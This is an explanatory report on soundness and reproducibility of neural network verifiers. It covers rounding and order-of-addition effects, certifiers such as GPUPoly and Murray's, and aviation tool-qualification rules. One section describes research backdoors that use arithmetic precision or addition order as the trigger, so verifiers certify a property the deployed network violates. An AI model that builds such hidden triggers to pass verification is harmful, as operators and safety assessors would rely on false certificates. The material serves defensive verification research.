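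α,β-CROWN won again, with 2344.0 points to 2278.6 for the newcomer Vibecheck. The main track had 1,135 incorrect results, a category that includes missing counterexamples. Agate, another newcomer, accounted for 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

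These totals can't show whether the new rule worked. SobolBox's errors fell from 55 or 437 to 2, but its credited "holds" verdicts also fell, to 204, so it gave far fewer answers that could be wrong. Ladner and colleagues published one set of scores and no total for the counterexamples that passed only with the tolerance. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs for "holds" verdicts, and at least until then, that missing total would show how often the result still depends on the last digits.

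## Networks built to change with the order of addition

Rounding differences unintentionally caused problems in the 2025 competition. In the same year, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that an attacker can use them to produce a false "holds" verdict. They built networks that satisfy the property being checked under the order of addition a verifier assumes but violate it under another.

### Two networks in one file

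A deployed network can give different outputs for the same input if the order of addition changes between machines or runs, even though it would give only one in exact arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the exact output, and practically sound if they enclose every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval bounds and their variants guarantee only theoretical soundness. Szász (2026) illustrates why with a short double-precision sum in the slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*. The exact total of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 is 2⁵³ + 2.

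| Order of addition | Result in double precision | Interval limits |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

In double precision, a computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice returns 2⁵³, because the only representable numbers just above 2⁵³ are even and each sum rounds back down. An interval calculation in the same order rounds its lower limit down and its upper limit up at both steps, so the interval contains both 2⁵³ and the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. If the interval calculation adds the two ones first, nothing needs rounding, and both limits equal 2⁵³ + 2. The interval then excludes the 2⁵³ that a computer using the other order returns.

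Interval limits cover the deployed network if it adds in the same order and precision as the verifier. The verifier rounds its lower end down at every step, so the lower end can't rise above the deployed network's rounded total. A verifier that doesn't know the order would have to allow for every possible order, and there are too many to try. Three numbers can be grouped in three ways, but ten can be grouped in 34,459,425 ways. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

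### A repeatable proof of the wrong thing

To test existing verifiers, researchers gave networks a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The trigger was the machine's arithmetic, such as its precision or order of addition, rather than a pattern in the input, as in most backdoors. The slides give the example of a network that labels every image in some region "panda" in the verifier's environment but gives the label "gibbon" in production. The attack worked on every verifier tested, including several well-known ones.

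Running the verifier again doesn't expose this kind of backdoor. Suppose a verifier always adds the two ones first and returns the limit 2⁵³ + 2 in a thousand runs, with identical bits on ten GPU models. It has run-to-run determinism, cross-hardware determinism and verdict stability, but the deployed network still returns 2⁵³. Replaying the proof from a log wouldn't expose the backdoor either if the checker also reasons about exact arithmetic. An assessor who wants to rely on the verdict needs evidence about how the deployed network does its sums.

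### How much ordinary networks are at risk

Rounding was known to cause false "holds" verdicts before these backdoors were built. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested networks that classify digits and small photographs. They darkened images until the verifier MIPVerify only just judged the network robust on them, then found nearby images that the running network labelled differently. They did this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs, and had to search separately for each because the rounding errors differed.

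Those images were almost exactly on the boundary of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a more conservative method is safe. Lipschitz-based certification uses an upper limit, L, on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class leads every other by more than L × ε, no input change of size ε or less can change the classification. L is usually higher than necessary, which leaves slack that might have been enough to absorb rounding errors.

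Murray found false certificates even from a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of its correctness. They occurred for three image classifiers trained in the usual way for this method, but only for changes to the image between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the standard test sizes for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

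Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the exact network hardly changed. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard size. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the running network labelled differently. There were 204 such cases for a clothing classifier and 370, or 7.9% of its certificates, for a classifier of small photographs. Murray's attack can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

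These results suggest that rounding is unlikely to cause problems for a developer who trained a network in-house, as long as the proofs have comfortable margins. Someone who buys a network can't assume the same, even if it has good test accuracy and passes a verifier based on exact arithmetic.

### An error bound that holds in every order

There is a way to cover all orders without listing them. When a computer adds a and b, it returns (a + b)(1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size. The number u is the unit roundoff, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. However a program groups n numbers, none of them goes through more than n − 1 additions, so none picks up more than n − 1 of these small factors. Leaving out terms of size u², this gives

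|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of addition. For 1,000 single-precision numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, it is 999 × 2⁻²⁴ × 100, or about 0.006. In double precision it is about 10⁻¹¹.

For the three numbers in the table, the formula allows an error just over 2. Starting with 2⁵³ gives an error of exactly 2, so a formula that covers every order could be only slightly tighter. If the order is known, the allowed error can be much smaller. In a balanced tree, each of 1,000 numbers goes through at most ten additions, and the allowed error falls from 0.006 to 0.00006.

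The order of addition doesn't affect whether the property holds when the proof's margin is larger than the error bound from the formula. Suppose a verifier proves that the exact value of that 1,000-term sum is always at least 0.05. The computed value is then at least 0.044 in every order, so the property y ≥ 0 holds on every machine that rounds in the standard way. If the verifier proves only that the sum is at least 0.001, the computed value could be as low as −0.005. The property may still hold on every machine, but the error bound isn't enough to prove it.

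A neuron also multiplies before it adds, which puts one more rounding on each term and changes n − 1 to n. In a network with several layers, each layer also magnifies the errors it receives. Murray bounds the error D after each layer by

D(this layer) = α · D(previous layer) + β,

where α is the most the layer can magnify an error and β is the new rounding error it can add. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in α,β-CROWN.) If every layer had α = 2 and β = 0.001, the bound would be 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two and 0.007 after three. After ten layers it would be 1.023, more than many proofs could spare. Networks with small weights keep α low, and so are much easier to protect this way.

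This calculation supplies the guaranteed δ required by the rule for portable counterexamples. To apply it to an α,β-CROWN proof, a developer would also have to allow for the verifier's own rounding, because, according to Murray, α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic both in the network and in its own calculations. The certification file would then contain three numbers: the smallest lower limit in the proof, a bound on the verifier's error, and a bound on the deployed network's error over the whole region. If the first exceeds the sum of the other two, the property holds in every order of addition.

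The bound holds only if no running total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Whether this happens can depend on the order of addition, so Murray's certifier checks for it first. The deployed network must also compute the same products. Jia and Rinard point out that some fast convolution methods, such as Winograd's, transform the numbers first and have larger errors. These methods need their own bound, as does hardware that reduces the precision of its inputs before multiplying them.

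Another option is to avoid floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which calculate with integers. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as it doesn't overflow.

### Testing GPUPoly's claim

Szász and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no verifier that is sound for a deployed network whose order of operations can vary. Müller, Serre and colleagues had claimed this soundness for their verifier GPUPoly in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), where they describe its output as containing all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. GPUPoly can prove a robustness property of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

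GPUPoly uses bound propagation with intervals in place of single coefficients, rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. To allow for other orders of addition, it also widens every term of a sum to the next representable number in each direction. Together, these double the memory it needs and more than double the number of operations. Murray found the same rule in the source code, which widens each product by one step in each direction and applies only outward rounding to the additions. Murray accepts without checking the claim that this covers other orders of addition.

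The widening rule works for the sum from the table. The next double-precision number below 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ − 1, and the next one below 1 is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. Adding these lower ends, starting with those near 1, gives slightly less than 2⁵³ + 1, which rounds down to 2⁵³. The limits therefore include the result of the other order.

With four ones instead of two, it fails:

- A computer that starts with 2⁵³ loses all four ones and returns 2⁵³.
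- GPUPoly's rule, with the ones first, adds four numbers just below 1 to 2⁵³ − 1. This gives slightly less than 2⁵³ + 3, which rounds down to 2⁵³ + 2.

The lower limit is 2⁵³ + 2, and the deployed result of 2⁵³ lies below it. A small fixed allowance per term can't be enough in general, because a number in a sum of n terms may go through n − 1 roundings. GPUPoly rounds its additions outward, which makes up for some of these roundings, but only those that occur in its own order of addition.

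So the rule that Müller and colleagues describe doesn't cover every order, and GPUPoly doesn't refute the 2025 statement. The example is deliberately extreme, and it is a single sum worked out by hand, not a run of the program. In most networks, the straight lines that enclose each ReLU probably add far more slack than the missing allowance would have, so an accidental false verdict is unlikely. But an attacker could look for a network without that slack.

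GPUPoly can certify a network running in either double or single precision, depending on the format of the data it receives. ERAN, the software package that contains it, always passes it double-precision data. Most developers deploy networks in single precision, so if they use ERAN as supplied, they get a certificate for arithmetic that their product doesn't use.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

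Murray's certifier combines the Lipschitz method with the error bounds above. It approves an image if, for every competing class,

lead − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here "lead" is the winning class's computed lead, E₁ bounds the rounding error in that lead at the image itself, and E₂ bounds the rounding error at every other input within distance ε. Suppose the lead is 0.8, L is 2 and ε is 0.3. The exact-arithmetic test then passes by 0.2. The image is still certified if E₁ + E₂ is 0.05, but not if it is 0.25.

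Rounding errors need a separate term because increasing the Lipschitz constant L can't account for them. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant.

The method's bound for each sum of products holds for any order of addition, so it answers the 2025 statement, at least for fully connected ReLU networks with standard rounding. Murray's computer-checked proof covers one fixed order, and the extension to all orders relies on a textbook result. The certifier is a Python program without a correctness proof. It rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier searches and approved nothing for the altered networks at the standard sizes.

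The table compares it with GPUPoly on five single-precision image classifiers. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and the tool certifies.

| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | Murray, single precision with measurements | GPUPoly, double precision | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
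| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

Allowing for rounding reduces the share of images that Murray's method certifies by less than three percentage points on four of the five networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, it eliminates more than half of the certified images. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, while the exact-arithmetic part of the test grows with ε. The input is about 207 times as large as ε for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the 62-class character network. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the character network has the same hidden layers and its certified share falls by less than one point.

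To recover part of the loss, the developer also runs the network in double precision on each image before deployment and measures how far the single-precision values differ. The measured difference replaces most of the worst-case estimate in E₁, and the double-precision values also tighten E₂. The certificate still covers every order of addition in the deployed network, because the certifier uses the measured run only to work out the exact lead at the image, and E₂ allows for any order.

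GPUPoly's single-precision mode certifies almost nothing on four of the networks, mainly because its own single-precision calculations round outwards at every step and the widening accumulates from layer to layer. Murray also tried a version that did the analysis in double precision and allowed for single-precision rounding only in the products. It kept 99.6% of GPUPoly's exact-arithmetic result on MNIST, but 35.4% on Fashion MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10.

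The comparison isn't quite even. GPUPoly had an easier task because it had to cover a smaller set of changes to each image. But the networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's tool. On networks without such training, L may be too large for the tool to certify much.

Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, plus a one-time calculation of up to 91 seconds for each image network. Neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding in double precision, but neither certified anything in half precision (u = 2⁻¹¹). A developer whose proofs have thin margins could therefore deploy the network in double precision, if the hardware is fast enough.

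### Verifying one order of addition

Instead of covering every order of addition, one can fix a single order and verify the program that uses it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) convert networks into C programs, which specify each operation that the ONNX file leaves open. General software verifiers can then, in principle, analyze every rounding step. Such programs suit small networks on microcontrollers.

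Such details can break properties that seem obvious. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. In single precision, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input, about 15.000003.

Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers know most of the right answers in advance. For functions and networks with a single input, they could run the program on every single-precision number in the range, which gives the right answer for the deployed code without a verifier.

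Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly and left the rest undecided. More than a fifth of the answers they gave were therefore wrong, which is far too many for certification evidence. They also had trouble with anything larger than a single layer.

The conversion to C also changed some answers. Manino and colleagues took 208 questions for which verifiers in the neural network competition had found counterexamples, and reran those counterexamples on the C programs. For two of the questions, one with five counterexamples and the other with six, none of the counterexamples still broke the property.

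FMIPVerify, a 2024 tool based on mixed-integer programming, is another verifier that is sound for floating-point networks. According to Murray, its developers tested it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those in the table. The Szeged group has also developed two verifiers that take the order of addition into account, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. In February 2026 Szász described them as the only verifiers that could bound the group's own backdoors, in work still being prepared for publication.

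## What certification rules say about repeatable tool results

The certification authority has to accept a verifier's output before a "holds" verdict can replace other evidence about an aircraft. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178, from the US organisation RTCA. Its 1992 version, DO-178B, let authorities qualify only deterministic tools, which seems to rule out a GPU verifier whose limits or running times change between runs. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interpreted "deterministic" broadly enough that it could include such a verifier, and later standards put more emphasis on whether a tool meets its stated requirements.

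### When a verifier needs qualification

In Order 8110.49, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), certification staff get three questions to ask about a tool:

- Can it put an error into the airborne software, or miss one that is already there?
- Will its output go unconfirmed by any other verification activity?
- Does the developer use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178B requires?

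A tool needs qualification if all three answers are yes, as they are for a verifier whose "holds" verdicts replace testing. If a separate program checks every proof, the second answer becomes no and the verifier doesn't need qualification. The checking program probably does, because nobody confirms its output.

DO-178B sets less strict requirements for verification tools, which can only miss errors, than for development tools, whose output becomes part of the airborne software. The FAA explains that a verification tool's mistake matters only if development introduces an error and verification misses it. Developers therefore have to test a verification tool only under normal operating conditions, and don't have to run robustness tests or measure how much of the tool's code the tests cover.

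A neural network verifier fits this category because it misses an error when it wrongly reports that a property holds. But the FAA classifies a tool by its effect on the product, and warns that a tool used during verification isn't always a verification tool. If a developer retrains the network on the verifier's counterexamples, the verifier influences what goes into the aircraft. Two runs may find different counterexamples, and the retrained networks will then have different weights. A developer can reduce this problem by verifying the final network again and claiming credit only for that last run.

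### Two readings of "deterministic"

*Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007), a research report for the FAA, quotes DO-178B, which defines a deterministic tool as one that produces "the same output for the same input data" when it operates in the same environment. The restriction to deterministic tools applied to both verification and development tools.

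Under a strict reading of "deterministic", a tool must always produce exactly the same output for the same apparent input. The FAA called this reading "often too restrictive" and told its staff to use a looser one, under which a tool counts as deterministic if someone can establish that every possible variation of its output for a given input is correct.

The FAA's example is a tool with a graphical interface that stores the user's diagrams in data tables. The order of the table entries affects the output, and the user doesn't control that order. The strict reading excludes this tool even if every ordering gives a correct result, while the looser reading may allow it. A GPU verifier has a similar problem when thread timing changes the order of its additions. Even under the looser reading, tools that affect the final executable image (the code that runs in the aircraft) must produce exactly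 the same output every time.

The looser reading is more demanding in one respect, because it covers all possible variations. A thousand runs that return "holds" aren't enough; the developer needs an argument that also covers runs that were never performed. For α,β-CROWN, the soundness proof by Wang and colleagues supplies part of that argument. The developer still has to account for the verifier's rounding errors and show that the program implements the method correctly.

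The strict reading requires only that runs agree. A program that answers "holds" to every question would pass, although it would fail other qualification criteria.

### Why industry found the rule hard to apply

Kornecki and colleagues found widespread confusion about determinism among companies that make or use development tools. Industry representatives criticised the determinism requirement because they didn't know how to show that a tool met it, and the researchers concluded that it "is not realistically testable". A tool on an ordinary workstation shares memory and processor time with other programs and calls operating-system routines that the developer can't fully inspect.

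One vendor's evidence for determinism was the tool's behaviour on more than 6,000 models that users had built over the years. Another relied on nonregression tests, which rerun old tests to check whether the results have changed. Both kinds of evidence cover only the cases that somebody tried. The survey behind the report was small, with 28 responses at a conference in 2002 and 14 more from a mailing to over 700 people. It concerned development tools, and the report is not FAA policy. The survey shows that the definition confused practitioners, but it is weak evidence of what authorities accepted.

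For their own research, Kornecki and colleagues rejected the FAA's looser reading and required one output for each input. They formalised this as a bijection, a one-to-one correspondence that also requires different inputs to give different outputs. A verifier can't meet that requirement because it has only three possible verdicts for an unlimited number of questions. Strict determinism needs only a function, which gives each input a single output but can give many inputs the same output.

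The definition also does not specify what counts as the output. Kornecki and colleagues raise this problem for code generators. Two differently written programs are different outputs if the output is the source code, but they may be the same output if it is the code's behaviour. For a verifier, the output could be the verdict alone or also include the limits and the record of splits. If runs differ only in the last digits of the limits, the verifier is deterministic under the first interpretation but not the second.

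The meaning of "the same environment" is just as important for GPUs. If the environment includes the GPU model and software versions, even the strict reading requires only run-to-run determinism. Different bits on another GPU model would not break the rule, because the environment has changed. An assessor should be wary if a developer argues that the environment also includes the chip's temperature and everything else running on the machine, because nobody could recreate such an environment and this definition would excuse almost any mismatch.

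One survey respondent argued that it doesn't matter whether a tool takes an hour or a few minutes to generate the same correct code. Kornecki and colleagues agree. This view is reasonable for a program that always runs to completion, but not for a verifier with a time limit, because a slow run can end in a different verdict.

### What changed with DO-178C and DO-330

In December 2011, RTCA published DO-178C and a separate document on tool qualification, DO-330. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, DO-330 was meant to replace DO-178B's guidance on tools and to encourage its use outside aviation.

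The newer standards replace the earlier two tool types with five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool does and on how critical the airborne software is, rated from A (most critical) to E. A verifier that automates one check and whose mistakes could only cause an error to be missed needs TQL-5. If the developer also uses its proofs to justify dropping other verification or development work, it needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B, and TQL-5 for levels C and D.

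Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, rewrote both standards as structured arguments, with each conclusion linked to the evidence it needs. For a TQL-5 tool, the developer has to show that:

- the tool operational requirements, which set out what the tool must do for its users, are correct and detailed enough
- the tool is correctly installed, and its functions and outputs comply with those requirements
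- the tool meets the needs of the software project
- its versions are identifiable, and the project uses only authorised releases
- known problems don't prevent it from meeting its requirements.

The list ends with quality-assurance reviews and communication with the authority. None of the objectives Holloway and Graydon give for TQL-5 or TQL-4 requires identical output on every run, so at these levels a demand for repeatability would mainly come from the operational requirements. However, they also note that DO-178C puts more emphasis than its predecessor on the full body of the document, so the list of objectives alone doesn't prove that determinism is irrelevant.

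TQL-4 adds several objectives that are relevant to a GPU verifier. The operational requirements must be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, and the tool's algorithms must be accurate. An assessor could reasonably use the accuracy objective to ask how far rounding can move a lower bound. The developer must also test every tool requirement and control the tool's environment.

The FAA's order no longer includes its looser reading. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), Order 8110.49A, replaced the earlier version and deleted chapters 5 to 16, including chapter 9 on tools. The FAA explained that other documents now covered the topics or that it had removed them, and that it wanted to avoid duplication and conflict. It did not specifically mention determinism, so the deletion is not evidence that the FAA had rejected its earlier view. A developer can still use the same reasoning,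 but can't cite the 2003 paragraph as a current instruction.

It would therefore be sensible to agree on the meaning of "deterministic" with the authority before running any proofs. When the FAA recognised DO-178C, it acknowledged that DO-178B contained ambiguities that applicants could misinterpret, and said it had used issue papers to explain its expectations for individual projects. The developer's certification plan would be a natural place to settle the question, since under the 2003 order it had to list the project's tools and explain why each did or didn't need qualification.

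### Four duties that affect reproducibility

Several rules affect repeated runs. The tool has to be deterministic, and the developer has to write requirements for it, record its environment, keep its results and be able to produce the evidence again.

The FAA wanted the operational requirements for a verification tool to describe its functions in terms that qualification tests could check. The requirements also had to cover the tool's operating system and any special hardware, and could include an analysis of what the tool would not do. For a neural network verifier, "If the tool returns 'holds', no input in the region violates the property in exact arithmetic" would be a better requirement than "The tool returns the correct verdict", which leaves open whether "unknown" is correct. The developer can test the first requirement on questions with known answers and support it with a mathematical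 argument. The limitations should include that the tool may return "unknown" and that its proof doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

The FAA required tests only for the parts of these requirements that the developer uses directly to set up, conduct, monitor or report verification. A developer who relies only on the verdict therefore has a good case for leaving progress messages and intermediate limits out of the tests. If the certification file also contains the smallest lower limit, that number is part of the evidence, and a difference in its last digit could violate the strict reading. Specifying a threshold in the requirement instead of an exact value could avoid this. For example, runs that give 0.0234567 and 0.0234571 both satisfy "at least 0.01".

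DO-178B and DO-178C projects have a document called the Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index. In both versions of the order, the FAA says this index is meant to help people reproduce the hardware and software environment. The criteria in the 2003 chapter on tools don't mention GPUs, but they call for a description of specialised hardware such as processors. An entry such as "one NVIDIA GPU running Linux" would leave out most of the details Cankaya lists for repeating a run.

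The 2003 order required developers to make a tool's test cases, procedures and results available for review. In the 2018 order, the FAA tells its engineers to check that the procedure for keeping, archiving and retrieving software data follows the approved plan. They also check that each tool that needs qualification has been qualified or, if qualification is unfinished, that the developer has documented the tool's configuration. If the only record kept from a neural network verifier were the word "holds", a later assessor would have very little to examine.

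When an engineer regenerates evidence, atomic additions and time limits can change the result even in the restored original environment. The criteria in the 2003 chapter don't specify a number of repeated runs. Qualification requires an exact repeat only under the strict reading of determinism.

The FAA called for an impact analysis of every change to a qualified tool. A careful developer would treat a new version of NVIDIA's software as such a change and rerun the qualification tests, even though the verifier's own code stays the same.

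### Cars and neural network standards

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard carmakers use, assigns a tool one of three confidence levels. The level depends on whether a malfunction could introduce or miss an error in a safety-related product, and on how likely the developer is to prevent or detect that malfunction. A verifier whose "holds" verdicts nobody checks would belong at the most demanding level. As in aviation, an independent check can remove much of the need to trust the verifier, and reliable checking of every proof could bring it down to the lowest level, where the tool needs no qualification. The developer also has to record the tool's version, configuration and environment.

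ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verifiers, to assess the robustness of neural networks. It can help a developer choose which properties to prove, but the certification authority still has to decide whether to accept the program that proves them.

### Aviation's unfinished rules for machine learning

Traditional software standards assume that engineers can trace source code to the requirements it implements. A neural network's weights come from training data, so they have no direct link to requirements. To fill this gap, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for aviation systems that use machine learning.

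The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change in service. It will also exclude the most safety-critical functions, those more critical than level C. The 2025 presentation doesn't discuss verification tools or repeated runs. It mentions graphics processors only as hardware that supports the deployed network.

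The networks in the first issue have fixed weights, and Cankaya's measurements show that such a network can repeat its results exactly, even on a GPU. EUROCAE's description of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software, is therefore misleading for these networks. If authorities assume that variation is unavoidable, developers may have too little incentive to remove it.

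The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also still working on its rules. In the second issue of its machine learning concept paper, published in 2024, EASA offered a set of usable objectives but said they were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It has explored formal methods separately in ForMuLA, a joint project with Collins Aerospace. The project's 2023 report used the example of a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part.

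EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses in September. A further proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

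In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The paper adds that an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA is discussing AI-based tools, while α,β-CROWN is a conventional program that analyses AI. But the principle is the same as the FAA's from 2003, and there is no obvious reason to apply a different one to verifiers. The paper contains no specific rule for GPU tools or repeated runs.

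### Three differences in front of an assessor

Suppose a developer submits a "holds" verdict and an assessor repeats the run with the same GPU, software and settings. The table applies both readings of determinism to three ways the two runs could differ.

| What the second run produces | Strict reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| "holds", but a smallest limit of 0.0234571 instead of 0.0234567 | passes only if the exact limit isn't part of the output | passes if both limits are valid after allowing for rounding |
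| "holds", but with seven subproblems instead of five | passes only if the search tree isn't part of the output | passes if every tree the program can build gives a valid proof |
| "unknown" after a timeout instead of "holds" | fails | can pass, because "unknown" makes no false statement |

The last-digit difference in the table is harmless if the verifier's rounding error is at most 0.0001, because both limits are far above zero. But suppose the two runs give 0.0000001 and 0.0000002, with the same possible error. An assessor who applies the strict reading to the verdict alone would have no objection, because both runs return "holds". Under the looser reading, the developer hasn't shown that either verdict is correct, because the true minimum could be negative. The strict reading can therefore miss an unproven verdict, which is more dangerous than a difference in the last digit.

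An assessor shouldn't object to different search trees if the developer can show that each tree covers the whole region and that the bounds are valid. Under the strict reading, treating the tree as part of the output could also penalize developers for providing more evidence. A developer who submitted the full proof record could fail because the next run split different neurons, while one who submitted only the verdict would pass.

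The change from "holds" to "unknown" is the hardest to defend under the strict reading. The developer could say that other jobs were slowing the machine, but would then have to explain why the recorded environment didn't include or prevent them. If the tool were required to answer within 100 seconds, the change would be even harder to defend, because the tool would have failed its own specification.

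Under the looser reading, the timeout doesn't cast doubt on the original proof. The FAA also required that variation not harm the intended use of the output, so the developer has to explain how the project handles an "unknown". One workable rule is to accept a stored proof and use other evidence for every property without one. This works only if the first run left a record the assessor can check.

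An assessor who follows the strict reading would worry most about the timeout, which is easy to notice but can't make a false property look true. An assessor who follows the looser reading would worry most about tiny positive limits, even if the verdict never changes. For a neural network verifier, the looser reading is the better guide to safety because it focuses on the dangerous error, a false "holds". It is harder to apply, though, because the assessor has to judge a mathematical argument about rounding instead of comparing two files.

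## Making an α,β-CROWN run repeat exactly

An assessor who reads "deterministic" strictly will expect two runs to agree to the last bit. To achieve this with α,β-CROWN, a team has to control the verifier, PyTorch, the NVIDIA libraries PyTorch uses, and the machine.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) provides the best evidence that an α,β-CROWN run can be made to repeat exactly, although its aim was to verify networks too large for one GPU's memory. In one of its methods, two A40 GPUs each store half of every weight matrix and assemble the full matrix just before they need it. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds should match those from a single GPU. Early comparisons showed a false 27-fold advantage for two GPUs because the single-GPU version was automatically enlarging its batches and pruning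 subproblems in the middle of the optimisation, while the two-GPU version did neither.

An added flag, force_synchronous, fixes the batch size and turns off both features along with early stopping. With the flag set, both versions processed 6,236 subproblems in ten rounds on a digit classifier with a batch size of 512, and 49,888 with a batch size of 4,096. On a convolutional image classifier, both processed 130 subproblems in five rounds, and their lower bounds were identical. The other method splits the sums themselves between the GPUs, which changed the bounds by 3 × 10⁻⁸ or more even on the simplest networks.

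Vorobyov and Ilyushin don't mention enabling deterministic kernels, so an uneven workload seems to have been a bigger obstacle to exact repetition than atomic additions. But a handful of runs on one GPU model can't rule out rarer differences.

### The verifier's own option

α,β-CROWN has an option for deterministic algorithms, off by default, which MathWorks describes as slower but better for reproducibility. The description doesn't list the PyTorch settings that the option changes. Those are in the verifier's source code, and they can change from one version to the next. A team should pick one version, read what the option does there, and add a few lines that print PyTorch's settings once the verifier has started.

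CTRAIN fixes its copy of α,β-CROWN to a single commit. The developers' guide, *Instructions for running the VNN-COMP benchmarks*, recommends the latest version. Using the latest version makes sense for comparing verifiers, but not for producing evidence that someone may have to regenerate.

### PyTorch and the libraries beneath it

PyTorch's main switch for deterministic execution is `use_deterministic_algorithms`. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, it selects a deterministic method for each operation that has one and stops the program with an error if an operation known to vary lacks one. Transposed convolutions have a deterministic method, but floating-point running totals on a GPU and the gradients of several pooling operations don't. Because α-CROWN tunes its slopes with gradients, verifying a network with one of those pooling layers might trigger the error.

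An error at least identifies the operation. With warn_only on, PyTorch instead prints a warning and uses the nondeterministic method. For some attention kernels this warning appears only once, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), so an engineer could easily miss it in a long log. A team collecting evidence should leave warn_only off.

One of the two PyTorch pages uses index_add on a GPU as its example of an operation that raises an error, while the other lists it among the operations with a deterministic method. The example is probably out of date, since Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed the deterministic method in 2024, but the contradiction is another reason to test the program instead of trusting the list. The switch also can't detect an operation that writes several values to overlapping memory in a varying order.

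Matrix multiplications may also need an environment variable to repeat exactly. When several streams of work run at once, the scratch memory cuBLAS picks can affect which method it uses. The documentation for an older version of PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* instructs users with CUDA 10.2 or later to set CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG to ":4096:8" or ":16:8", meaning eight buffers of 4,096 or 16 kibibytes. Without it, some operations raise an error in deterministic mode. The current page no longer mentions the variable, but setting it takes little memory and protects a team that has frozen an older version.

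cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for convolutions, has two settings that are easy to confuse:

- With "benchmark" on, cuDNN picks its method by timing, as TensorFlow did in the tests by Schlögl and colleagues, so a team should turn this off.
- With "deterministic" on, cuDNN avoids methods that vary by themselves. PyTorch's main switch has the same effect, but "benchmark" still needs turning off separately.

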